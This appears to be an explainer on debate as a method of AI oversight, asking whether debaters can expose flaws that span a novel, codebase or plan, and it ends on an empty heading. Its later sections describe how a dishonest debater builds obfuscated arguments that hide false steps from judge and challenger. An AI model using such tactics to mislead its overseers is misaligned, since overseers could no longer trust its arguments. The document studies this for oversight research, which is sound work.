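# Whether debate and cross-examination can expose flaws that span a whole novel, codebase or plan

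## Debate, judges and flaws that no single passage shows

In research on AI oversight, debate is a procedure in which two debaters argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do. The debaters and the judge may be people or AI systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's errors, so the judge can reach a sound verdict without mastering the subject.

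People often want a large artifact judged, meaning a whole piece of work such as a novel, a codebase (all the source code behind a piece of software), a research project or a plan. Some defects are in one place, like a misspelled name or a function that divides by zero. A global flaw is a defect that no single excerpt shows when read alone. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, mention an example from the quantitative social sciences. An AI agent with some data and an open-ended question computes hundreds of statistics for different subgroups of a population, then builds its analysis on the most surprising one. Every table in the resulting paper can be correct, but among hundreds of comparisons a few will look striking by chance. A reader can suspect that the finding is one of these only after learning about the calculations that the agent discarded.

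Researchers disagree about whether debate can bring such flaws to light when the judge cannot read the artifact.

### Why the judge does not read everything

The most obvious reason is length. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) deals with AI-written stories of up to 100,000 words. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours to read the longest, and must also compare passages to check that they are consistent. A novel of 40 chapters has 780 pairs of chapters that might contradict each other, and a novel of 80 has 3,160. The paper identifies the work of checking consistency, which grows faster than the text, as the bottleneck in writing long stories by machine.

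Even if a human judge has time to read one work in full, they may not have time to make all the judgments needed to train an AI system. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming system that learns by producing large pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a codebase. Without some shortcut, a human expert would have to review every pull request carefully.

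A judge may also read every word and still miss the flaw because they lack expertise. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and basing the physicist's pay on how good the answers look to a layperson. Paying this way rewards lazy and incorrect answers.

When an artifact is too big for the judge to review in full, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it in their statements. This works only if the revealed parts are sure to be genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden.

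### A debate, turn by turn

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates of this sort between people, most of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Each debate was about a reading-comprehension question with one right answer and one wrong answer, based on a science fiction story. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters. The researchers randomly assigned each debater an answer to defend. Both debaters could read the whole story, but the judge could read none of it.

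The judge first read the question and gave a probability for each answer. The debaters then wrote their opening statements simultaneously, without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B took turns. Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes copied word for word from the story. The interface highlighted these quotes so that the judge could rely on them. On each turn, the judge could ask questions or say which point still needed support. The judge also gave new probabilities, which the debaters could see, and decided whether to end the debate or continue for another round.

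Scores gave the judge and debaters a reason to play well. The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. Before the penalty, a judge who ends at 70 percent on the correct answer scores about −0.51, and one who ends at 80 percent scores about −0.32, so an extra round that moves the judge that far gains much more than the 0.05 it loses. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's own answer. The experiment needs a judge who doesn't know the story, and the penalty also discourages debates long enough for the debaters to reveal all of it. Together, the two debaters could show at most about 1.8 percent of an average story per round. The same amount of text would be roughly 0.1 percent of a 100,000-word novel.

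In a debate about an artifact, the defender says that it is sound and the challenger says that it has a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues sketch how such a debate over a pull request might go. The challenger claims that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The defender traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The challenger disputes one step, a call to a library (code that other programmers wrote), saying that the library doesn't behave as the defender assumes. The defender cites the library's documentation. The challenger replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one running in production. The judge now has only one narrow fact to check, and can do so without understanding the pull request.

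Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues one side to the judge with no opponent. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and had twice the space per speech so that the judge would see as much text as in a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy, so the comparison is also relevant outside the laboratory.

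*Factored evaluation* means splitting an artifact into parts, judging each part separately and combining the verdicts. The research organization Ought (2020) tried it on arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument, and a claim counted as true only if every step passed. In a debate, by contrast, the judge usually reads the whole exchange.

*Cross-examination* means questioning a debater or an author to check the answers against each other and against the artifact. Barnes and colleagues devised a version in which the question goes to a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement at issue. The copy has no access to anything said later in the debate, so it cannot tailor its answer to fit.

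A *witness* is a set of passages or observations that is enough by itself to prove a flaw. The word comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, where a witness is evidence that can be checked quickly even if it was hard to find. A *commitment* is a definite statement that a debater must make before knowing which part of it the opponent will attack. For example, a defender who has to state the cost of each half of a project in advance cannot move an expense from one half to the other after the challenger chooses which half to examine.

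### A novel, a codebase and a plan

Three invented artifacts will serve as test cases.

In chapter 3 of the novel, a widow buries her husband in March 1911, but in chapter 31 their son remembers his father dying in the autumn of 1913. An editor who reads only one of these chapters would find nothing wrong and approve it. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, call this type of plot hole a continuity error and define it as a proposition whose negation follows from everything else that is true in the story. When they test AI models on such errors, they ask for the sentences that contain the error and the sentences that establish the fact it contradicts. For the novel, one sentence from each chapter would be enough, and the pair is a witness. To see the contradiction, the reader must also know two things that neither sentence states, that a man dies only once and that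 the son's father is the husband buried in chapter 3. Ahuja and colleagues account for such knowledge by including the reader's background beliefs in their definition.

In the codebase, one module of a drone's software measures altitude in metres and writes the number to a shared record. A second module reads the number and treats it as feet, so when the drone is at 3,000 metres, that module acts as if it were at about 914 metres. A reviewer who sees only the first module finds a correct measurement in a sensible unit, and one who sees only the second finds correct arithmetic in feet. The second module's tests pass because its programmer wrote them in feet too. The witness consists of the line that writes the number, the line that reads it and the definition of the record, which stores the number without a unit. NASA lost a Mars orbiter in September 1999 to a similar error, an undetected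 mismatch between metric and US customary units.

A plan for building a clinic has 1,024 steps and a budget of $10 million. The steps cost $10,500 on average, so the total is $10,752,000. A reviewer who looks at one step, such as hiring a crane for a week, compares the price with the going rate and correctly finds it fair, and so do the reviewers of the other 1,023. The flaw is in an aggregate claim, meaning a claim about a rate, a total or an average over the whole artifact, and no single step is at fault. If the prices were listed in one column, a spreadsheet could add them up. In a plan written as prose, where estimating the cost of each step takes some judgment, somebody has to price all the steps first. A few excerpts would not be enough to show the flaw. If every step cost exactly $10,500, the challenger would have to show the judge 953 of them before the sum passed $10 million.

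Ought's film reviews produced messier examples than dates, units and sums. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. Two short quotes supported it, in which the reviewer called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, which was clear from remarks scattered through the full review, such as a mention that one of them had finished college. In some cases, a quote slightly longer than the 200-character limit would have corrected the judge. In others, the necessary context was spread across the whole review, which could be 5,000 characters long, so the honest debater had no short passage to quote.

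### Where opinions divide

On one view, debate can expose flaws that span a whole work even if the judge doesn't see all of it. The debaters do see all of it, and they can narrow their dispute to something small enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues base this view on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They say experiments are needed to find out whether that claim holds in a particular setting.

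The opposing view is that debate cannot expose such flaws in general. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Irving himself said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that this problem still has no good solution.

A more recent view is that debate works when a conclusion would survive a few mistakes among the claims supporting it. If such a conclusion is false, many of those claims must be false, so a challenger who tests a handful has a fair chance of finding a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Li and colleagues have turned this idea into debate rules with mathematical guarantees. It grows out of Barnes and Christiano's concession that one could still trust an argument if it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

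Much of the disagreement is about whether a small witness exists, whether a debater can find it, and whether the judge can use it. Some of these can be true when others are not. The novel has a witness of two sentences, but the challenger must notice one clash among hundreds of pairs of chapters, and an AI debater that wrote the novel may never have noticed it either. The codebase has a witness of three excerpts, and a challenger who suspects trouble with units knows roughly where to search. In the plan, no small set of prices is a witness, so the challenger needs another way to show the flaw, such as getting the defender to commit to subtotals.

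If a challenger shows the judge the two dates in the novel, the defender can reply that the son is misremembering and that the author intended it. The judge can't tell whether this reply is any good without reading the rest of the book. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, 2026) gives some evidence on both finding flaws and using them, from code and logic tasks whose answers a program can check. Debate improved on consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic, who plays the challenger's part, was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's speeches as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge took the critic's disagreement as testimony and checked less than it did without a critic.

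## The case that debate can reach whole-artifact flaws

Irving and colleagues observed that long arguments are usually long because they branch, which gives hope that debaters can narrow a dispute about a whole artifact to one small point. A conclusion rests on several claims, and each of those rests on several more. A judge working alone would have to follow every branch, but a debate follows only one. If a debater's conclusion is false, either it doesn't follow from the claims under it, which the judge can notice, or at least one of those claims is false. The opponent names a false one. The debater has to support it with further claims, which must include another falsehood, and the opponent names that one in turn. The dispute narrows until it concerns something the judge can check.

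"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither describes every possible destination, but their exchange is still evidence about what they left out, because each would have made a better point if there had been one. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, she loses, because she has admitted that her first answer was not the best.

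For this to work, the judge must treat one refuted claim as enough to lose the debate. Irving and colleagues worry that people will find this unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one misleading point, and Alice exposes the misleading one, the judge may still believe the other. The judge must also hold the challenger to its earlier claims. In another of their examples, Alice says a proof thousands of pages long is wrong and that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. Bob derives the lemma from earlier results. Alice cannot attack those results, because she said the lemma was the *first* mistake, so the only thing left to check is whether the lemma follows from them.

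Irving gave a political version of the argument in his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Robert Moses, a powerful New York official, wrote state bills with trick clauses that gave him more power, and legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills. Irving said that a second Robert Moses opposing the first could have defeated the strategy by pointing to the clause. The legislators could then have read it. A cost overrun spread across a plan is harder to expose, because the challenger has no clause to point to.

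### Finding an overrun in ten halvings

Suppose the 1,024 steps of the clinic plan really cost $10.4 million, a little less than in the earlier version, and the defender claims they cost $10.0 million. To prove the overrun from prices alone, the challenger would still have to show the judge the price of nearly every step.

Instead, the judge asks the defender to commit to two subtotals, one for steps 1 to 512 and one for steps 513 to 1,024. The judge adds them. If they don't come to $10.0 million, the defender has contradicted its own claim and loses. If they do, at least one of them is too low, because the true subtotals come to $10.4 million. The challenger picks a half that is too low, and the defender must split that half in the same way. With invented figures, the debate might go like this:

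| Halving | Steps in each half | Defender's two subtotals | Half the challenger picks | True cost of that half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | $5,100,000 + $4,900,000 | $4,900,000 | $5,300,000 |
| 2 | 256 | $2,400,000 + $2,500,000 | $2,500,000 | $2,750,000 |
| 3 | 128 | $1,300,000 + $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,400,000 |
| 4 | 64 | $640,000 + $560,000 | $560,000 | $710,000 |
| 5 | 32 | $270,000 + $290,000 | $290,000 | $390,000 |
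| 6 | 16 | $150,000 + $140,000 | $140,000 | $210,000 |
| 7 | 8 | $70,000 + $70,000 | $70,000 | $120,000 |
| 8 | 4 | $32,000 + $38,000 | $38,000 | $78,000 |
| 9 | 2 | $15,000 + $23,000 | $23,000 | $58,000 |
| 10 | 1 | $9,000 + $14,000 | $14,000 | $46,000 |

The judge never sees the last column. After ten halvings, the defender is committed to a price of $14,000 for a single step, such as hiring a crane for a month. The judge looks up the going rate, finds that it is $46,000 and rules for the challenger after checking ten additions and one price. If the plan had really cost $10.0 million, the defender could have given the true subtotal every time, and the last price would have been right whichever halves the challenger picked.

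A debate can therefore be short even when the witness is large. A witness is made up of pieces of the artifact, and here it must contain nearly all of them. The debate is short because the defender keeps making new statements, and each gives the challenger something to contradict. If the plan had 2,048 steps of similar cost, the witness would be about twice as large, but the debate would need only one more halving. A plan with a million steps would need 20 halvings in total.

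The price of the crane does not by itself prove that the plan is over budget, because a careless defender could get one subtotal wrong and lose in the same way with a plan that was within budget. The judge can infer an overrun only if a defender with a sound plan would have avoided the mistake.

The example also assumes that both debaters know the true subtotals. If the whole shortfall is in one step, a challenger who picks halves at random without them will reach that step about once in 1,024 debates. Irving wrote in a forum comment that results of this kind need some guarantee that the second debater knows what the first one knows. He expects this to hold when the debaters are similar models and the challenger can see the defender's thoughts or the material the defender is working from, but not when the defender is a much stronger or very different model. Even well-matched debaters may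 both be unable to find an error, which is the main objection to this line of argument.

The judge must also be able to recognize a wrong price. A cleverer defender would spread the $400,000 evenly, understating each step by about $391. If every step cost the same, the debate would end with the defender pricing a step at $9,766 when it costs $10,156. A judge who can read the price in the plan will catch this, but if the price is an estimate, both figures may seem fair. Irving and colleagues describe a similar weakness in debates about simulations that involve chance. A dishonest debater can choose the random events so that every step is plausible but the final outcome is extremely unlikely.

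Irving describes debate as a fast way to evaluate a large computation that the judge could in principle do by following every branch. On this description, debate can at best produce the verdict the judge would have reached by going through the whole plan. A judge who always underestimates the price of cranes would approve a plan that budgets too little for them, whether they read all of it or judged a debate about it.

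Costs are also unusually easy to combine. Irving and colleagues say that zooming in on one consideration works perfectly when a simple operation like addition combines the considerations, but that it is unclear whether it gives the right outcome in general. They also say that a debate about an average needs subsets the judge can understand and debaters who can compute the figure for each one. "Steps 513 to 1,024" meets both requirements. It's harder to say what the subtotals would be for a claim that a novel's characters are convincing.

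### What a quick judge can settle in principle

Irving and colleagues introduced the halving game with prime numbers. Alice states how many primes are below some very large number, and how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob picks that half, and they repeat this until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which a computer can check quickly. For numbers of up to 100 digits, this takes about 330 halvings.

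The same method works for a process that runs step by step. Suppose the defender of the drone's codebase claims a simulated flight of a million time steps ends safely. The defender writes down the software's complete state at the midpoint, and the challenger says which half of the flight contains an error. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after 20 halvings they disagree about a single step. At that step, the shared record contains the number 3,000, and the defender says the second module will act as if the drone were 3,000 metres up. The judge runs the step and sees the module treat the number as feet.

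Irving and colleagues generalize these games in a theorem about PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.) They model the judge as a procedure *H* that runs quickly and accepts or rejects. A debate about a question *q* then has the form

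∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

This means Alice can open with a statement *x*₀ and then answer whatever Bob says in each round so that the judge accepts at the end. The theorem is that for every question in PSPACE there is a quick judge and a debate of manageable length in which the side with the right answer can always win.

With only the first statement and no Bob, the formula describes questions whose answer has a witness the judge can check quickly. Complexity theorists call this class NP, and Irving and colleagues compare it to training a single AI system whose answers a person checks. Researchers widely believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. Counting primes is in PSPACE, although nobody knows a short, quickly checkable proof for every such count. The theorem also covers a judge who can look at only a few consecutive statements at a time, much as an amateur can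 check each move of a Go game and then count the score. Irving and colleagues suspect that people restricted in this way would make more mistakes.

The theorem assumes that the judge never errs and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Alice and Bob need to know the true counts. For 100-digit numbers, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁶⁶ operations, far more than any computer could perform. They call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and do not expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

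*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxed the original framework's assumption about computing power, under which an honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Under the paper's new rules, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, even when the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. The rules also cover AI systems whose behavior involves chance.

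A winning strategy for the honest side is useful only if training produces debaters who play it. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* (2026), which announces a research organization that Irving helped found, calls debate useless if its stable outcomes are safe but practical training cannot reach them. The organization hopes to prove that, with enough training time and data, debate would make the chance of unsafe behavior tolerably low. Such proofs would rest on simplifying assumptions about training, and the organization does not expect to prove the result for actual neural networks.

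### How little the judge has to inspect

The judge in the budget debate has even less to do if the defender writes out all 1,024 prices at once, along with the 1,023 sums that lead from them to $10.0 million. The challenger points to one of these 2,047 entries, and the judge checks only that price or addition.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures a judge's work by the number of bits the judge must inspect in the artifact and the debate transcript combined. It treats the question as a calculation on an artifact of *n* bits, carried out by a circuit of *s* gates, each of which computes one bit from two others. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. If her final answer is wrong, some gate's output doesn't match its inputs, and the other debater, Bob, gives that gate's number. The judge reads the number, which takes log₂(*s*)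 bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

If every bit of an *n*-bit artifact can affect the answer, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two bits next, so 19 readings can lead to at most 524,287 different bits. In a million-bit artifact, some bits would then be out of reach whatever happened in the debate, and a flaw could depend on one of them. Twenty readings can lead to 1,048,575 different bits, which is enough. Choosing at random where to look helps very little, because a judge who is allowed to be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂(*n*) − 3 readings.

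The main theorem is that a judge who inspects a number of bits proportional to log *n* can settle every question in PSPACE. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, in which the judge also gets a fixed sheet of advice for each length of artifact.) Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this by having the judge delegate the judging itself. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have made on reading the transcript, and Bob points to a step she got wrong. The researchers call this cross-examination, though Barnes and Christiano use that term for questioning a saved copy of a debater.

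Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to read only around 20 bits of a million-bit artifact, however complex the question. Twenty is the minimum, and the guaranteed upper limit rises slowly with the size of the calculation, reaching 43 for a circuit of a trillion gates. Twenty bits is less than three letters of ordinary computer text. But a person checking the price of a crane must read what the plan says about the job, and probably look at a supplier's website as well. For human judges, the bounds are therefore a better guide to how many places to look than to how much to read.

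This shifts the work to the debaters. Alice's statement is now as long as the entire calculation, and both debaters again have unlimited computing power. The judge's reasoning must also be explicit enough for Alice to write out, which is not true of a person's or a large language model's reasoning. The paper lists limited debaters and opaque judges among its open problems, and leaves open whether debates between real language models would need as few readings as the theory predicts. One practical advantage of writing everything out at once is that the debate takes two moves instead of ten or twenty. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI models' accuracy decayed after a couple of turns of adversarial argument.

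The judge can look at so little partly because the debaters know a check is possible. Irving and colleagues played an informal game in which two debaters could see a picture of a cat or a dog and the judge could not. Each debater could say anything but could reveal only one pixel in the whole game. If Alice said that a certain pixel was green and Bob knew it wasn't, he could win by revealing it, so if he didn't, he conceded her claim. Irving and colleagues report that the honest player usually won.

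### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues also ran an experiment without human participants. They used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The digit is a property of the whole image, since a single white pixel could belong to a 5, a 6 or an 8. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize digits from four or six pixels chosen at random from the white pen stroke. Both debaters saw the full image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels from the stroke. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could query the judge as they searched, which made them very strong players.

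In the main version, each debater named its digit at the start, and the winner was the one whose digit the judge then considered more likely. The liar had nine wrong digits to choose from, and the researchers counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. In a second version, the liar did not have to name a digit, and won if the judge settled on any wrong answer. The judge was right about this share of the images:

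| Pixels the judge saw | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison with random pixels, because in both cases the judge chose among all ten digits. Debate raised the judge's accuracy by 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 points with six, even though a liar picked half the pixels. Irving and colleagues suggest that an image is likely to contain more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. Commitment added another 25.5 points with four pixels and 14.5 with six. A liar who has named a digit can't switch to whichever wrong digit best fits the pixels already shown.

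The judge saw less than 1 percent of each image, so the experiment shows debaters revealing a property of a whole that the judge could not see. But a few pixels are usually enough to tell one digit from another. In that respect the images are like the novel with two contradictory sentences and unlike the budget.

In most of the successful lies, the debater claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The judge was especially easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the debaters could reveal only pixels from the stroke, so the honest debater couldn't show the judge a black spot where an 8 would have been white. A challenger has the same trouble when the flaw in an artifact is something missing, like a safety check that a codebase never performs. No excerpt shows that the check is absent, but the challenger can ask the defender where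 it is.

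## The case that large arguments can hide their flaws from both debaters

In the budget debate, the challenger always knew which of the defender's subtotals was too low. Barnes and Christiano found that real challengers often lack this knowledge. In 2019 and 2020, they and their colleagues ran debates between people and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win. But no rule change stopped the tactic of defending a false answer with an argument so long that neither debater knew where it went wrong.

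### Debates about icebergs and pipes

The work began at the AI company OpenAI. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require a careful grasp of physics but little mathematics. One problem is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Only the debaters understood the problems well. To judge the later debates, people had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

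Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. A smaller improvement over judges working alone would not have been enough, because they wanted honesty to win systematically. Their first debates, in free text, fell short even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. The researchers then required each debater to support an answer with two to four short claims, and limited each new round to one disputed claim from the previous round. When debaters exploited ambiguous words, the researchers added cross-examination.

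The remaining problem appeared when Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one pipe than from another. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest debater could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, which says that a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt water farther. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but when she played the honest debater she couldn't name the false step. Under the rules at the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

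The honest debater could have asked the judge to weigh the perpetual motion argument against the one from Bernoulli's principle. Barnes and colleagues did not want to depend on this because the judge would have to assess the overall strength of two large arguments. They expected that to work badly in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

### How to build an argument that neither side can fault

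Barnes and Christiano use the term *obfuscated argument* for an argument whose conclusion both debaters know is false, though neither knows which steps are wrong. Only a few steps are false, and the argument has too many steps to search. Giving the challenger access to everything the defender knows doesn't help, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the false steps are either.

Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can build an argument whose flaws are hidden from both sides. The debater picks a subclaim related to the answer they have to defend, one that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. If the answer is wrong, at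 least one of these two claims is false, but nobody knows which. The debater defends each of them in the same way and keeps repeating the process.

They also show how this works in formal logic. Let *F* be the false conclusion and let *A* be a statement with a 50 percent chance of being true. The dishonest debater claims *A*, and also claims that *A* implies *F*. To defend these two claims, the debater picks two more uncertain statements, *B* and *C*, and makes four claims:

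- (1.1) *B* ⇒ *A*
- (1.2) (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*
- (2.1) *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)
- (2.2) (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)

The arrow means "implies", and a claim of this form is false only when the part before the main arrow is true and the part after it is false. The first two claims together prove *A*, and the last two prove that *A* implies *F*. Whatever the facts are, exactly one of the four is false:

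| If *A* is | and | the false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| false | *B* is true | 1.1 |
| false | *B* is false | 1.2 |
| true | *C* is true | 2.1 |
| true | *C* is false | 2.2 |

A challenger who doesn't know whether *A*, *B* and *C* are true has a one in four chance of attacking the right claim. Each further round doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false, so after ten rounds there is one false claim among 1,024.

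Their other example uses RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two very large primes. Nobody knows the primes, but a quick test shows that the number is not prime. In a debate about whether it has any prime factors, the honest debater presents the test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X* and none larger. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one to attack, round after round, could find the factors, which is far beyond any known method. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version in which the dishonest debater divides the range into many intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the challenger has to check every interval to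 be sure of finding one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that mistakes in the proof about the test would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. If nobody has found a mistake, that is good evidence that the proof is correct, but not that the dishonest debater's claims about *X* are. They were more worried about physics, where they could see no such difference. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The early branches of these arguments gave no clue about which side contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it without checking every claim.

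The evidence for this is informal. Barnes told Filan (2021) that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed" them. They had not firmly shown by experiment that the tactic works, but she was still pessimistic. Obfuscation arose naturally in these debates, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues take as a sign that trained debaters would probably end up using it in some settings.

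### What the judge sees

Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps, all of which must be true, and one of them is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the false one. Otherwise, the judge sees 20 correct steps, just as if the whole argument were sound. A judge who initially thought the argument was as likely to be flawed as sound should still put the chance of a flaw at 49.5 percent after finding nothing wrong in 20 steps. To have a 95 percent chance of finding the false step, the judge would have to check 950 steps.

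The challenger normally improves the judge's odds of finding a flaw by pointing to the step that contains it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for AI safety, says that with an obfuscated argument the challenger can do no better than guess at random.

The judge can't tell from the speeches whether the argument is flawed. An honest challenger to a flawed argument and a dishonest challenger to a sound one both say that there is probably an error somewhere but that they can't say where. In both cases the defender replies that an error is too unlikely to worry about. If the defender wins unless the challenger points to an error, obfuscated arguments get through. If the challenger wins without having to point to one, honest defenders lose whenever their arguments are long. Some protocols designed to avoid obfuscated arguments accept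 this drawback.

Barnes and Christiano looked for signs that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. One possible sign is that the argument differs from the reasoning that led the debater to the answer. But an honest debater may have reached the answer through intuitions and shortcuts that a judge would not accept, and would then also have to construct a different argument. Another possible sign is that the argument is long and fails if any one of its many claims is wrong, but honest arguments can be like this too.

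Barnes and Christiano sketched some honest arguments for comparison. One already had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. Among the claims at the bottom, which the judge would have to assess, the largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100 percent or 96 percent likely to be true. Such small differences matter when there are many claims, because 30 independent claims that are each 96 percent likely to be true have only a 29 percent chance of all being true. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Another honest argument, about icebergs, had more than 20 claims, and only one of its branches had reached something a judge could settle. The honest debater would probably have lost if the debate had turned to one particular claim,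 because that part of the argument needed restructuring.

Better rules cannot remove the difficulty entirely. Li and colleagues give the example of a research paper that relies on a statistical assumption because most of the literature supports it. If the defender says that 50 of 99 published papers support the assumption, one wrong paper among the 50 would overturn the majority, so the challenger must check them all. They also prove a limit on every protocol that treats human judgment as a black box, using people's verdicts without any information about how they reach them. The limit implies that if the only argument for a conclusion requires every claim in it to be true, the number of verdicts needed to find a false claim grows in proportion to the number of claims at the bottom of the argument.

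Obfuscated arguments undermine the hope that debate could deliver the verdict a judge would reach by following every branch. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls them the primary way in which debate could fail to match that full process. Expanding the whole debate would expose an obfuscated argument as false, but debaters with limited computing power may never get that far. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters are limited, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify themselves. In complexity terms, this reduces the reach of debate from PSPACE or more to a class called MA, which contains the questions for which a "yes" answer has a proof short enough to write out in full and check quickly, with some use of random choices. If the debaters can write out the whole argument, they can give it to an AI model trained to check steps as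 a person would, so there is little need for an elaborate debate.

### Knowing more than one can argue

An honest challenger could escape the problem by giving a short argument of their own that the artifact is flawed. Barnes and Christiano doubt that such an argument is usually available. They say experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of an answer, but can much less often write down, in a reasonable length of time, an argument that justifies the same confidence and that a layperson can understand and verify at every step.

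They give two reasons for this gap. Experts have concepts that make their reasoning compact, and the same argument becomes much longer without them. Experts also trust these concepts partly from experience, not because they have derived them from simpler principles. Barnes gave Filan an example from physics. A debater may know that it is usually safer to analyze a certain kind of problem in terms of energy than forces because this has worked better on the problems they have tried. If the opponent says that forces have worked better, neither debater can prove their claim to the judge.

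In principle, the debaters could play a halving game over their past experience. One would state how well the energy method had worked on each half of the problems they had seen, and the other would challenge whichever figure was wrong. Barnes called this impractical because an efficient learner keeps the lesson and forgets the individual cases. She and Christiano began to look for other ways to check such knowledge, but she told Filan that they had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work.

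Design reviewers are often confident that a system will fail but unable to say which part is at fault. Suppose an engineer reviews a drone's codebase in which dozens of modules exchange numbers through a shared record. She has worked on many systems built this way and seen most of them fail in flight, so she is confident that this one will too. When the defender asks her which module is wrong, she doesn't know, and the defender then shows that each module works as documented. If the judge requires her to name a fault, she loses even though she may be right, but if the judge takes her word for it, a dishonest reviewer could get any codebase rejected by claiming the same experience.

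The gap can also hurt an honest defender. Suppose the codebase is sound, and its programmers know it well enough to notice an error in any part of it. Their failure to find one is then good evidence that there is none. But Barnes and Christiano point out that the debater may be unable to convince the judge of this familiarity, and in that case the judge can't tell the argument for this codebase from an obfuscated one. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments small or robust enough for a debate to verify.

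### When the challenger knows where to look

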